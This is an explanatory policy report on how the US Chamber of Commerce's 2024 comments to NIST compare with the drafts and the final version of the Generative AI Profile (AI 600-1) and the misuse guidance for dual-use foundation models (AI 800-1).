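# The US Chamber of Commerce and NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)

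## What was NIST writing, and how could business comment?

The Generative AI Profile is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released a first draft on 29 April 2024 and published the final version on 26 July as NIST AI 600-1. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had directed the agency to write it. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, wrote to NIST twice in 2024 about work that came out of that order. It sent the first letter on 2 February, before NIST had released any draft of the profile, and the second on 9 September, about a different document.

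### A standards agency and its framework

In *AI Innovation Lab*, Tabassi (2024), then NIST's chief AI advisor, gave the agency's mission as promoting "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" through measurement science, standards and technology. NIST does not regulate AI companies. It cannot license a model or fine its developer, so a company can ignore NIST's AI guidance without breaking the law. The guidance becomes legally binding only if someone else makes it so, as when a legislature writes it into a statute or a customer writes it into a contract.

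NIST was also short of money and staff for the job. In *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (Miller, 2024), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the agency "notoriously underfunded, understaffed" and described its output under a six-month deadline as "really quite heroic." With so few resources, NIST had good reason to rely on what outsiders sent it.

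The profile builds on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released on 26 January 2023 for any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the framework as voluntary and developed through a public request for information, several drafts open to comment, and a series of workshops. NIST later followed much the same process for the profile.

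The framework splits risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a bank might want a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Under "govern," the bank decides who is responsible for the chatbot and what rules apply to it. Under "map," it works out where people will use the chatbot, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under "measure," it tests, for instance, how often the chatbot misstates a fee. Under "manage," it ranks the problems it has found and acts on them, which might mean fixing, restricting or removing the chatbot. NIST divides each function into numbered categories and subcategories, and the profile uses the same numbers.

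The framework is general. Its four functions apply to both a credit-scoring formula and a program that writes essays, and it contains little about the particular ways the essay-writing program can fail. A profile fills that gap. *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that profiles show companies how to put the AI RMF into practice, either in one sector or across several. Tabassi's timeline, for example, includes a profile on inclusive hiring. The Generative AI Profile cuts across sectors, so a hospital, a bank and a film studio would all work from the same text.

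### The order and the calendar

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce a long list of AI assignments, many of them for NIST to carry out. NIST explains in the final text that the profile responds to section 4.1(a)(i)(A) of the order, which called for a "companion resource" to the AI RMF for generative AI. It was due on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the signing. Other parts of the order called for guidance on evaluating what AI systems can do, a report on synthetic (AI-generated) content, a plan for working with other countries on AI standards, and guidelines on red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The red-teaming guidelines were mainly for developers of "dual-use foundation models," the order's term for powerful general models that could pose serious risks to security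 or public safety.

NIST had set up a Generative AI Public Working Group in June 2023, months before the order. Miller said the group had more than 2,500 volunteer experts. NIST planned to combine the group's work with public responses to a request for information (RFI), a notice in which an agency asks for input before it drafts anything.

NIST published that RFI on 21 December 2023, with a deadline of 2 February 2024. Respondents had six weeks, including the holidays, and could submit no more than 25 pages. NIST (2023) asked for "specific and actionable" information over general statements and listed many topics, several of them central to business concerns. It asked how to divide the work of managing risk among developers (who build AI systems), deployers (who put them to use) and end users. It also asked whether small organizations as well as large ones could afford red-teaming. Every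 topic was open to comments on costs and ease of implementation, so a company that thought a safeguard too expensive could explain why, with figures.

NIST did not accept confidential submissions and warned that everything it received would become part of the public record. A firm with sensitive data might well prefer to let a trade association make the argument in general terms.

On 29 April 2024 NIST released four drafts, which together ran to more than 200 pages by Miller's count. The agency set out the purpose of each in a bulletin (NIST, 2024):

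- NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, was to help organizations manage the risks of generative AI.
- NIST SP 800-218A was to help developers write secure software for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, as a companion to an older NIST framework on secure software.
- NIST AI 100-4 surveyed technical ways to label, trace and detect content that AI has generated or altered.
- NIST AI 100-5 proposed a plan for working with other countries and standards bodies on AI standards.

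NIST used answers to the RFI for three of these drafts. For the fourth, on secure software, it drew instead on an online workshop held on 17 January. A company's February letter could therefore have shaped the April draft of the profile, even if the company never wrote again.

The comment period ran until 11:59 p.m. on Sunday 2 June. That gave readers almost five weeks from the release, though NIST (2024) did not publish the formal notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, until 7 May. Anyone could comment, free of charge and without a lawyer, by email, by post or through the government's regulations website. But reading four technical drafts in a month takes staff time, which a large company or association can spare more easily than a small firm.

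NIST lists 82 submissions on the profile alone, none of them from the US Chamber of Commerce. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented, as did trade groups such as BSA, TechNet and the American Bankers Association, several AI safety organizations, and the attorney general of Tennessee, on behalf of 14 states. NIST had warned that it might disregard late comments, but it listed four that arrived after the deadline, including one from the telecoms association USTelecom dated 26 June.

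NIST published the final profile on 26 July, a date also given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). Two of the other April drafts became final the same day, while the report on synthetic content came later. NIST also opened a separate consultation that day on new draft guidance from its US AI Safety Institute about the risks of generative AI and dual-use foundation models.

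### What the April draft contained

The April draft had two main parts, a list of twelve risks and a much longer set of suggested actions for dealing with them. NIST limited the list to risks that are new with generative AI or made worse by it, as JD Supra's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) notes.

| No. | Risk | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN Information | Easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
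| 2 | Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence, often known as "hallucination" |
| 3 | Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Content that incites violence or encourages self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Data Privacy | Leaks or exposure of personal information |
| 5 | Environmental | The energy and other resources that large models consume |
| 6 | Human-AI Configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, and systems that deceive them |
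| 7 | Information Integrity | False or unvetted content, produced cheaply and at scale |
| 8 | Information Security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| 9 | Intellectual Property | Output that copies protected work without permission |
| 10 | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent |
| 11 | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Hateful or discriminatory output, and output that becomes too uniform |
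| 12 | Value Chain and Component Integration | Data, models or software from suppliers whose quality or origin is hard to check |

The list ranges from weapons information, which concerns a handful of leading developers, to confabulation, which affects almost any office that uses a chatbot. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford, called the draft "a commendable first step" but objected that some entries were not risks in the ordinary sense. Their example was number 12. Badly cleaned data from a supplier harms nobody directly but makes another risk on the list worse. They also found number 6 too broad for anyone to manage as a single risk. Both points matter in practice because companies often put one named person in charge of each risk.

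The actions took up far more space. Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance* (2024) reports that there were more than 400. NIST arranged them in tables by AI RMF function and subcategory, gave each action a code, and listed the risks it addressed.

Information Integrity, number 7, shows how this worked. A company that sells stock photographs might add an image generator to its website. A customer could then make a convincing picture of a riot that never happened, and the picture could spread with no sign of where it came from. One defense is provenance, which is a record of the content's source and later changes, either attached to the content or hidden inside it. A watermark can carry this record, and so can metadata, the descriptive information stored in an image file.

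NIST listed action MP-2.1-005 for this risk. It began "Review efficacy of content provenance techniques on a regular basis" and went on to suggest updating protocols where necessary. In the code, "MP" stands for the map function, "2.1" is a subcategory of the AI RMF, and "005" marks the fifth action in that subcategory's table. To follow the suggestion, the photo company might crop, compress and screenshot a sample of its generated images, check whether the watermark survives, and switch to another method if it does not. It would then repeat the test some months later. The action does not specify the interval, the test or the acceptable failure rate, so the company would choose them.

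The work involved varies by company, though the action's wording is the same for all. A company that built its own generator can test and change the watermark itself, while one that licenses a generator may have no access to the watermarking and be able only to question its supplier. The action also depends on a provenance technique already being in place. A separate action, MG-4.1-008, covered building digital watermarks, blockchain records or similar tools into AI-generated content. Murray and colleagues doubted that every company could do this immediately, because some of the technology was still immature.

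Other actions were easier. MG-4.1-004 suggested feedback forms, emails or hotlines for users to report problems, which most firms could set up within a week. GV-4.3-003, one of the more demanding actions, proposed minimum performance thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision before deployment. A few actions concerned internal audits, but Murray and colleagues pointed out that many developers had no internal audit function.

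The draft's more than 400 actions differed greatly in weight, so a company would want to know which ones came first. NIST marked some parts of the tables as "foundational," meaning, in the draft's words as quoted by Miller, "the minimum set of actions to be taken." The label didn't narrow the list much, because NIST applied it to whole subcategories rather than single actions, and most subcategories received it. Murray and colleagues estimated that this left several hundred foundational actions, and they urged NIST to sort the individual actions into core and non-core.

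Miller's summary described the tables as listing actions that organizations "must take." That is too strong, because the document was voluntary and companies could choose the actions that suited them. But a reader could understandably get that impression from a text with several hundred numbered steps and a stated minimum.

### The Chamber and C_TEC

The US Chamber of Commerce is a private federation, founded in 1912, that lobbies Congress and federal agencies for its members, which include companies of all sizes, state and local chambers, and trade associations. It has no connection with the Department of Commerce. Its Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC) handles technology policy and corresponded with NIST about AI.

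The Chamber's membership is broader than that of a group like BSA, which speaks for software companies. Some Chamber members build AI models, but far more buy AI to help run a shop, a clinic or a factory. Builders and buyers can want different things from the profile. A buyer may welcome guidance that pushes its supplier to disclose more about a model, while the supplier may see that disclosure as an expense or a threat to its trade secrets.

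## What did the Chamber tell NIST, and when?

The Chamber probably did not comment on the April draft of the Generative AI Profile. It is not on NIST's list of commenters for that draft, or on the lists for the other three April drafts, which covered secure software (list in NIST, 2024), synthetic content, and global standards.

This is not proof, because the lists have gaps. In stored copies, NIST's list for the synthetic-content draft has one entry with a date but no name, and its list for the standards plan has two. The lists are alphabetical and those entries fall among the G's and H's, so they are unlikely to be the Chamber's, which would come under C or U. But NIST's list for the profile also omits the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, although PSC (2024) announced that it had submitted comments on the profile on 29 May. A Chamber letter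 could have been left out in the same way. However, the Chamber posted its February and September letters on its own website, and no letter on the April draft has turned up there or elsewhere. If one exists, it should be in the government's online docket for the drafts, NIST-2024-0001.

Other business groups did comment. BSA (2024), for example, asked NIST to match the profile's recommended practices to each organization's role, revise its advice on independent audits, and tailor red-teaming to specific circumstances. It also wanted companies to have full legal use of copyrighted and personal data for training. The Chamber may have agreed with some of this, but there is no record that it told NIST so.

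### The request for more time

On 9 January 2024, the Chamber and eleven other associations asked NIST for at least 60 more days to answer the RFI. Axios' *Industry pushes for AI executive order comment delay* (2024) had described the letter a day earlier. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024), the groups argued that the questions were too complex for the time allowed and that NIST had published them during the holidays. They pointed to topics such as model validation, the detection of synthetic content and the "economic feasibility" of safeguards. Six of the eleven other associations, including BSA and TechNet, later commented on at least one of the April drafts.

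NIST refused a 60-day extension, which would have moved the deadline from 2 February to 2 April, less than four weeks before it released the April draft. The agency probably had little time to spare, because its own deadline under the order was in July.

The refusal clearly annoyed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which opened its letter of 2 February by warning that haste can lead to "sloppy and ill-informed policy developments." It said that business could now offer only limited feedback, and that the result might be "potentially inferior rules." The Chamber seems to have written the letter in a hurry. It gave the order's number as 14410 instead of 14110, and left a drafter's reminder, "(Cite Gensler AI Letter)," in a footnote.

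### The letter of 2 February

Michael Richards, then C_TEC's director of policy, signed the letter. It ran to about a thousand words, far short of the 25-page limit.

The Chamber supported a companion document for generative AI. Its *CTEC Response and Feedback to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* had already asked for generative AI "profiles." The Chamber's main request was that the companion complement the AI RMF and keep the framework's core components. A company that had already organized its work around the framework's four functions could then add checks for generative AI to its existing process instead of starting a second one.

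The Chamber also had "strong concerns" about a one-size-fits-all approach, which it thought would limit innovation and keep companies from adapting best practices to their own needs. It asked for guidance that depends on risk and context. For example, it would make little sense to require the same tests of a bakery that uses a language model to name its cakes and a clinic that uses the same model to summarize patients' records, because a mistake in a summary could hurt someone.

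The Chamber next argued that existing laws govern AI, cybersecurity, intellectual property and data privacy, and that NIST should build on them. It asked for guidance on how NIST's recommendations line up with the rules in sectors that already enforce risk management. A bank whose supervisors already oversee its risk controls, for example, could then see which of the recommendations it had covered. This guidance would be useful but a large job for NIST, since each sector has its own rules. The Chamber also did not explain how one companion document for generative AI could apply across the economy and still address each sector's particular risks.

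The Chamber also asked NIST to help bring industry-supported standards into international standards bodies. This request can be consistent with its complaint about one-size-fits-all guidance if global standards set common terms and methods but let each company decide how much to do, though the Chamber did not say this explicitly.

The Chamber came closest to making an argument about burden when it discussed company size. It wrote that businesses that use AI differ greatly in scope, and that many will lack the "means, resources, or specializations" that a single framework might require. It asked NIST to be "mindful" of this. It did not propose a remedy, such as a shorter list of actions for small firms, and it gave no cost figures, although NIST had invited comments on cost.

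After asking for risk-based guidance for each industry, the Chamber made its most practical suggestion, that NIST explain how far a deployer can rely on its vendor's red-teaming. Suppose an insurer licenses a model to draft letters about claims, and the vendor reports that its red team found no serious problems. The vendor may have tested whether the model helps with weapons or malware, but not whether it misstates the terms of a flood policy. The insurer needs to know which tests it can accept and which it must run itself. Many Chamber members would face this question.

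The Chamber was vague about synthetic content. It said that developers can do only so much on their own, and that everyone involved should address the problem in a way that accounts for the risk, the industry and the use. This has some merit, because a developer can mark an image as AI-generated, but a website may remove the mark when someone uploads the image. But the Chamber took no position on watermarks, provenance records or detection tools, and asked only for "further discussions."

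The last topic was hallucination, the April draft's "confabulation." The Chamber explained that language models make things up because they are statistical models that make predictions from vast amounts of text, some of it unreliable. It described three ways to reduce the problem:

- Developers can curate the training data.
- They can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer.
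- They can give the model more kinds of input, such as voice and video.

The first two are common methods, though a shop that licenses a chatbot can rarely curate its training data. The third, which the Chamber described as adding voice, video and audio "to code", is hard to follow, and the Chamber cited no evidence that it works. The Chamber did not ask NIST to do anything about hallucination, so the passage reads more like background than a request.

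The Chamber used the word "voluntary" only once, in the passage on vendors' red-teaming. It did not argue that the guidance should remain voluntary or ask NIST to say so more clearly. It seems to have taken this for granted, even though it also called the likely outcome "rules." It discussed the demands that guidance makes on companies in terms of the companies' size and means. It did not object to any particular safeguard as too expensive, and NIST had not yet published any specific suggested actions for it to object to.

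### The letter of 9 September

On 9 September, the Chamber commented on *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), draft guidance that the US AI Safety Institute had released alongside the final profile in July. Comments were due that day, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) deals with deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help develop a biological weapon, automate a cyberattack or generate sexual images of children. It sets out seven objectives, from anticipating misuse before training a model to publishing information about how the developer manages the risk. For each objective, it suggests practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and documents that could show what a company had done. It doesn't cover bias or hallucination,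 and the institute referred readers to the Generative AI Profile and other guidance for those. The Chamber's letter is therefore about a narrower document meant for far fewer companies, and is not a late comment on the profile.

The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, so readers can compare each of the Chamber's six points with what changed.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the draft did not do what the executive order required. The order called for guidelines that promote "consensus industry standards" and for guidelines on red-teaming. The Chamber said the draft did not use established standards such as the AI RMF and NIST's framework for secure software, and did not give specific guidance on how to run a red-teaming test.

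The Chamber's claim was overstated. The institute had written that the draft built on the AI RMF, and one of the draft's practices contained nine recommendations on red teams, covering matters such as their independence, goals and access to the model. These were general principles and did not include a test procedure. The Chamber also quoted the order's sentence on red-teaming but left out the next one, which called for guidelines on "assessing and managing" the safety of dual-use foundation models, a fair description of what the institute had written.

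The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) names the secure-software framework in its practice on unauthorized access, where the first draft mentioned only "applicable cybersecurity best practices." It also cites a memorandum of 24 October 2024, issued after the Chamber's letter, in which the president directed the institute to write guidance on testing these models and managing their risks. This gave the document a second, clearer mandate.

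**Duties across the AI life cycle.** The Chamber complained that the draft focused "entirely" on the developers of foundation models and gave them unrealistic responsibilities. The institute had mentioned downstream developers, deployers, auditors and others, but said they were "not the focus" because the original developers do most to determine what a model can do, who gets access to it and what safeguards it has.

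The second draft has a new section on the rest of the supply chain, with steps for eight groups, from cloud providers and app stores to government agencies and the public. The original developers remain the main audience. Chamber members that build models could welcome a wider sharing of responsibility, but the draft now also addresses members that only deploy them. The institute suggested that deployers start from the information their developer shares and then review the seven objectives, "if necessary," with particular attention to safeguards and monitoring. The Chamber had asked in February how far a deployer could rely on its vendor, and in September it was asking, in effect, for deployers to take on more of the responsibility.

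**Marginal risk** is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing technologies already pose. If a model gives a would-be attacker only what a search engine would have found, its marginal risk is small, even if the text looks alarming. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency of the Commerce Department, had recommended marginal risk as the standard in a July 2024 report on models whose weights are widely available. (Weights are the numbers that define a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it.) The Chamber feared that NIST and the NTIA would end up with different standards.

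The first draft already contained much of the idea. Practice 1.2 recommended estimating how much a model would help an attacker compared with other resources available to them, such as other models and digital tools. But it did not use the term, and the comparison was one recommendation among many. The institute put the comparison in the second draft's statement of scope, so the guidelines apply to the "additional or novel misuse risk" a model introduces. This is the closest match between the Chamber's letter and the new text.

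The Chamber repeated its long-standing view that policymakers should take a risk-based approach, judging AI against "human legacy systems" and weighing restrictions against the benefits lost. This approach makes good sense for a tool that reads X-rays, which can be compared with a radiologist. It is harder to apply to misuse, where the useful comparison is with what an attacker could do without the model.

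The first draft already suggested weighing benefits against misuse risks, as part of a practice in which each developer would set its own threshold of unacceptable risk for each type of threat. The institute replaced that practice with one on matching safeguards to a model's expected capabilities, and recommended considering the costs and benefits of those safeguards. It also noted that practices may vary with "the size and resources of the developer," which resembles the Chamber's point from February more than anything in its September letter.

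The Chamber worried that the draft could cut deployers off from the best open-source generative AI. It argued that access to model weights helps outsiders find and fix flaws, and it asked for a crosswalk (a point-by-point comparison) between the draft and the July report on open weights. The institute was seriously concerned that developers have very limited means of withdrawing a model or monitoring its use once they release its weights to the public.

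The second draft keeps that warning but gives open developers more practical advice. For example, they might offer a model through a controlled online service before releasing its weights, or work with hosting platforms to deal with versions altered for misuse. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes the aim as "proportional application" to open models. None of the draft's five appendices is the crosswalk that the Chamber wanted.

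**Transparency.** The Chamber supported keeping records of how companies manage misuse risk, but asked NIST to make clear that companies need not publish them. It worried that the details could help attackers. The first draft did not call for publishing everything, since it said companies could share documents with the public or with "select parties." But it did recommend giving information to independent recipients who could publicly disclose a company's failings.

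The institute dropped that recommendation. It wrote instead that documents could serve for internal record-keeping, and that a company might share sensitive details only with national security authorities. But it still recommended that developers publish regular transparency reports, with the results of safety evaluations and as much detail as they can safely disclose.

### Who gets the credit, and what happened next

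The second draft moved closer to the Chamber's positions on marginal risk, the supply chain, open models and sensitive documents. The Chamber's letter was at most one influence among several, since many others commented and some requests overlapped. NIST said it had received feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The AI Alliance, which also commented in September, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. SIIA, the software and information industry association, had also pressed for changes, including labeling practices as "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the added guidance for the supply chain and several changes that matched its own earlier feedback.

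The changes also reveal little about the profile, because they came from a different consultation and the institute made them almost six months after the profile was final.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March. By October 2026 the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The last two words reflect a Trump order renaming AI "super intelligence." *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

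The NIST AI 800-1 guidelines seem to have stalled, and no final version appears to have followed the draft. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called them a draft when it was updated in March 2026, but it is a company blog post and therefore thin evidence.

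## Did the final profile meet the Chamber's requests?

The final profile met the Chamber's general requests better than its specific ones. NIST cut the number of suggested actions roughly in half and stopped calling any of them a minimum, which gave companies much of the flexibility the Chamber wanted. But it didn't explain how far a company can rely on its vendor's tests, or how the guidance fits the rules in particular industries. There is little sign that the Chamber's letter caused the changes.

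### What changed between April and July

The number of risks stayed at 12. *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order* put the number in the April draft at 13, but this seems to have been a mistake, because the trade association SIIA (2024) listed all 12 by name in its comments on the draft.

NIST renamed four of the risks. "CBRN Information" became "CBRN Information or Capabilities," so it now covers help with designing a weapon as well as facts about weapons. "Environmental" became "Environmental Impacts." NIST also moved hateful content from "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" to the risk about violent content. The first is now called "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" and the second "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content." This division makes sense for a company that puts one person in charge of each risk, because filtering out slurs and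 threats is a different job from checking whether a model rates women's résumés lower than men's.

The list of actions changed much more, shrinking from over 400. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools 270 Days Following President Biden's* put the July figure at "just over 200," and the final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has 212 action codes, with 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage.

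An appendix to SIIA's letter gives some idea of where NIST made the cuts. It lists, by code, more than 50 draft actions that SIIA wanted NIST to refine. NIST numbered the actions in order within each subcategory, so the draft had at least as many actions in a subcategory as the highest action number SIIA listed for it.

| AI RMF subcategory | Actions in the April draft | Actions in the final profile |
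|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.7 (security and resilience) | At least 21 | 9 |
| Measure 1.1 (choosing how to measure risks) | At least 19 | 9 |
| Govern 6.1 (third parties) | At least 15 | 10 |
| Measure 2.10 (privacy) | At least 14 | 3 |
| Measure 2.8 (transparency and accountability) | At least 13 | 4 |
| Measure 1.3 (independent assessment) | At least 10 | 3 |

The five "measure" rows together had at least 77 actions in the April draft, more than the whole measure function has in the final text. But NIST did not drop everything it removed from a subcategory. For example, it moved the draft's suggestion of minimum performance thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision from Govern 4.3 to Govern 1.3.

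Halving the number of actions also doesn't halve the work, because some of the remaining actions contain several tasks. NIST suggests in a single action, GV-6.2-003, that a company align its incident response plans for third-party generative AI with the impacts it has identified, communicate the plans, decide who owns each function, rehearse, improve the plans afterward, and review them against data protection and other laws. NIST also encourages companies to apply the general activities in the AI RMF and its Playbook, a companion set of suggestions, in addition to the profile's 212 actions.

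The most important change was probably that NIST removed the "foundational" label, which it had used in the April draft to mark a "minimum set" of actions, and stated no minimum in the final profile. SIIA counted over 315 actions with that label in the draft, about 50% more than the total number of actions in the final profile.

NIST also changed how it described the profile's scope. According to SIIA, the draft used "generative AI" generally to mean dual-use foundation models. In the final text, the term generally means generative foundation models, and NIST treats dual-use models as a subcategory. A company with an ordinary text generator can therefore use the profile without deciding whether its model is dangerous enough to meet the order's definition.

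The profile's legal status stayed the same. Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* described all four April drafts as voluntary. In the final profile, NIST calls the AI RMF voluntary in the introduction and describes the profile's main themes as voluntary in an appendix.

### The Chamber's requests, one by one

The requests in the table come from the Chamber's letter of 2 February 2024, *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5, and 11*.

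| The Chamber's request | April draft | Final profile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a one-size-fits-all approach | Companies should prioritize by their "unique situations," but over 315 actions form a minimum | No minimum; companies "may choose to tailor" how they measure risks | Met |
| Complement the AI RMF and keep its core | Follows the framework's functions and subcategories | Does the same, and links each risk to the framework's traits of trustworthy AI | Met, mostly in April |
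| Account for differences in companies' resources | More than 400 actions | 212 actions, but no separate advice for small firms | Partly met |
| Build on existing law | Includes the AI RMF subcategory on legal requirements | Suggests following "applicable laws and regulations," including privacy and copyright law | Met in general terms |
| Show how the guidance aligns with rules in specific sectors | One text for all sectors | One text for all sectors, with two sector rules as examples | Not met |
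| Explain how far deployers can rely on vendors' red-teaming | Many actions on third parties, but little separation of developers from deployers | Suggests reassessing uses that earlier testing did not cover | Partly met |
| Hallucination (background, with no specific request) | Lists "confabulation" as a risk | Links 18 actions to it | Nothing to meet |

**Flexibility.** NIST had already told companies in April to prioritize actions that suited their own situations, but SIIA pointed out that the next sentence, about the minimum set, seemed to contradict this. NIST resolved this by removing the minimum. NIST also lists features that affect a system's risk, such as its architecture and training data, who has access to the model, and what people use it for. Companies may measure risks differently depending on these features and put more resources into harms that are more likely or more severe.

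Because of this flexibility, companies get less help deciding where to start. An online shop with a simple chatbot now has 212 suggestions and no indication of which matter most. It can skip those for risks it doesn't face, such as weapons information, but it has to work out which ones those are.

**Resources.** Fewer actions should help small companies most, since even reading the list takes time. NIST also defines a profile as depending partly on the user's "resources," which fits the Chamber's request. But it did not write a shorter version for small firms or estimate what any action would cost. The closest thing to practical help was Dioptra, free software for testing how well AI systems withstand attacks, which NIST released separately on the same day as the final profile. NIST suggested that small and medium-sized businesses could use it to check developers' claims, and recommends it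 by name in action MS-2.3-004. A firm would still need someone who could run the tests and interpret the results.

Some of the remaining actions look impossible for a typical deployer. In MG-3.2-003, NIST suggests documenting a pre-trained model's training data, architecture, training time and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training). NIST lists deployment, monitoring and work by third parties as the tasks for that subcategory, but not development. A clinic that licenses a model could ask its vendor for these details, but couldn't find them on its own. NIST says some actions won't apply to everyone, but it leaves companies to decide which.

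**Existing law and sector rules.** NIST did little more than acknowledge existing law. The only action under the subcategory on legal requirements, GV-1.1-001, suggests that companies align their development and use of generative AI with applicable laws, which they must do anyway. MP-4.1-003 is more useful because it suggests connecting new AI policies to a company's existing legal, compliance and risk management work. This is close to what the Chamber wanted when it asked NIST to build on existing rules.

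The final profile mentions only two sector-specific rules, one on breaches of health data and one on crashes of self-driving vehicles. Both appear in an action about reporting incidents. NIST did not compare its suggestions with the rules that banks, insurers or hospitals already follow.

In MG-3.1-003, NIST suggests reassessing the risks of third-party models when a company deploys them for uses "that were not evaluated in initial testing." Under this suggestion, an insurer whose vendor has tested a model for malware but not for mistakes about flood policies would run its own tests on those policies. NIST also suggests writing contracts that let the buyer evaluate the vendor's processes, and reviewing vendors' system cards and model cards, which describe how a model works and how it performed in tests.

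This answers part of the Chamber's question. The insurer knows not to rely on the vendor for uses the vendor never tested, but it doesn't know how much to trust the malware tests or what evidence to ask for. The appendix discusses red-teaming in some detail, but it describes who can do the testing, from members of the public to specialists and AI systems. It doesn't discuss when a buyer can accept someone else's results. A small insurer may also get little from the right to evaluate a vendor, because it is unlikely to have much bargaining power over a large AI company.

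**Hallucination.** NIST's explanation of why models make things up was much like the Chamber's. But its 18 suggested actions on confabulation include none of the Chamber's three remedies. They include checking the sources that a system cites and testing it under realistic conditions. A deployer can do both, even if it has no control over how the developer trained the model.

### What other groups asked NIST to change

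Comments on the April draft are better evidence of what prompted the revisions, because the commenters had read it. SIIA called the draft "a strong foundation" but made seven recommendations, several of which resemble the Chamber's February requests.

SIIA's clearest success was that NIST dropped the "foundational" label for actions. SIIA had argued that not every company should have to take all the foundational actions for every system, and warned that some might place an unreasonable burden on small and medium-sized firms. But NIST did not provide the further guidance SIIA requested on which actions to prioritize and on best practices for smaller companies.

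SIIA also wanted NIST to organize the risks around the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the AI RMF, such as safety, reliability and privacy. It argued that eleven of the twelve risks fit under them, and that a shared structure would make it easier to coordinate with other countries. NIST kept its list of twelve but noted the relevant characteristics under each risk. For environmental impacts, the one risk SIIA thought didn't fit, NIST listed "Accountable and Transparent" and "Safe."

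On transparency, SIIA objected to draft action MP-4.1-012, which covered ways of making results reproducible, including sharing data "publicly or privately." SIIA feared this would create security risks and expose valuable intellectual property. The final profile has no equivalent action. SIIA also argued that third-party audits of AI lacked standard tools and methods, and should not be among the "must have" actions. The final actions do not mention third-party audits. NIST instead suggests independent evaluations "proportional to the identified risks," which gives companies more choice but still involves outsiders.

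SIIA had less success on content provenance. It thought the many draft actions on this topic were premature, since NIST's own draft report on synthetic content described large gaps in the technology. NIST removed the suggestion to build watermarks, blockchain records or similar tools into AI-generated content, but more than 30 of the 212 final actions still mention provenance. Many are about measuring how well the methods work, which is reasonable when the technology is immature.

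BSA's requests had mixed results too. The final profile is not much better than the draft at matching practices to each organization's role. BSA did better on independent audits and red-teaming, since NIST now says that different kinds of red-teaming may suit different uses. NIST took no position on the use of copyrighted data for training, and wrote that the relationship between generative AI and copyright was still under debate.

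The nonprofit researchers Murray and colleagues also criticized the profile. They had wanted NIST to separate core actions from the rest, which would have left companies with a shorter and more meaningful minimum. NIST instead removed the minimum altogether. It also kept two entries that they had criticized, on suppliers and components and on how people interact with AI. NIST partly answers their complaint that some entries aren't really risks by explaining in the final text that it named each one after an outcome, an object or a source of risk.

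The final profile also includes actions that some companies may find demanding, such as protecting whistleblowers and having a plan to halt development of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

### Who influenced the changes?

The order of events is the main reason to doubt that the Chamber had much influence. NIST received the Chamber's letter, which warned about one-size-fits-all guidance, twelve weeks before it released the April draft, but the draft still set a minimum of more than 315 actions. NIST removed that minimum only after SIIA, Murray and colleagues, and perhaps others objected. The February letter may have made NIST more receptive to those objections, but the later comments are a simpler explanation for the change.

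There are also more specific signs of SIIA's influence. When it asked for a risk-based approach, SIIA listed features that affect a system's risks, including its architecture, "training mechanism," "training libraries" and applications. It also discussed different levels of access to models. The corresponding passage in the final profile covers the same features, often in the same words. The draft probably lacked this material, since SIIA would otherwise have had little reason to ask for it.

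SIIA also pointed NIST to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024. In a footnote to the final profile, NIST uses that report to group the twelve risks another way. NIST must have added the footnote after April, but it could easily have found such a prominent report without SIIA's help.

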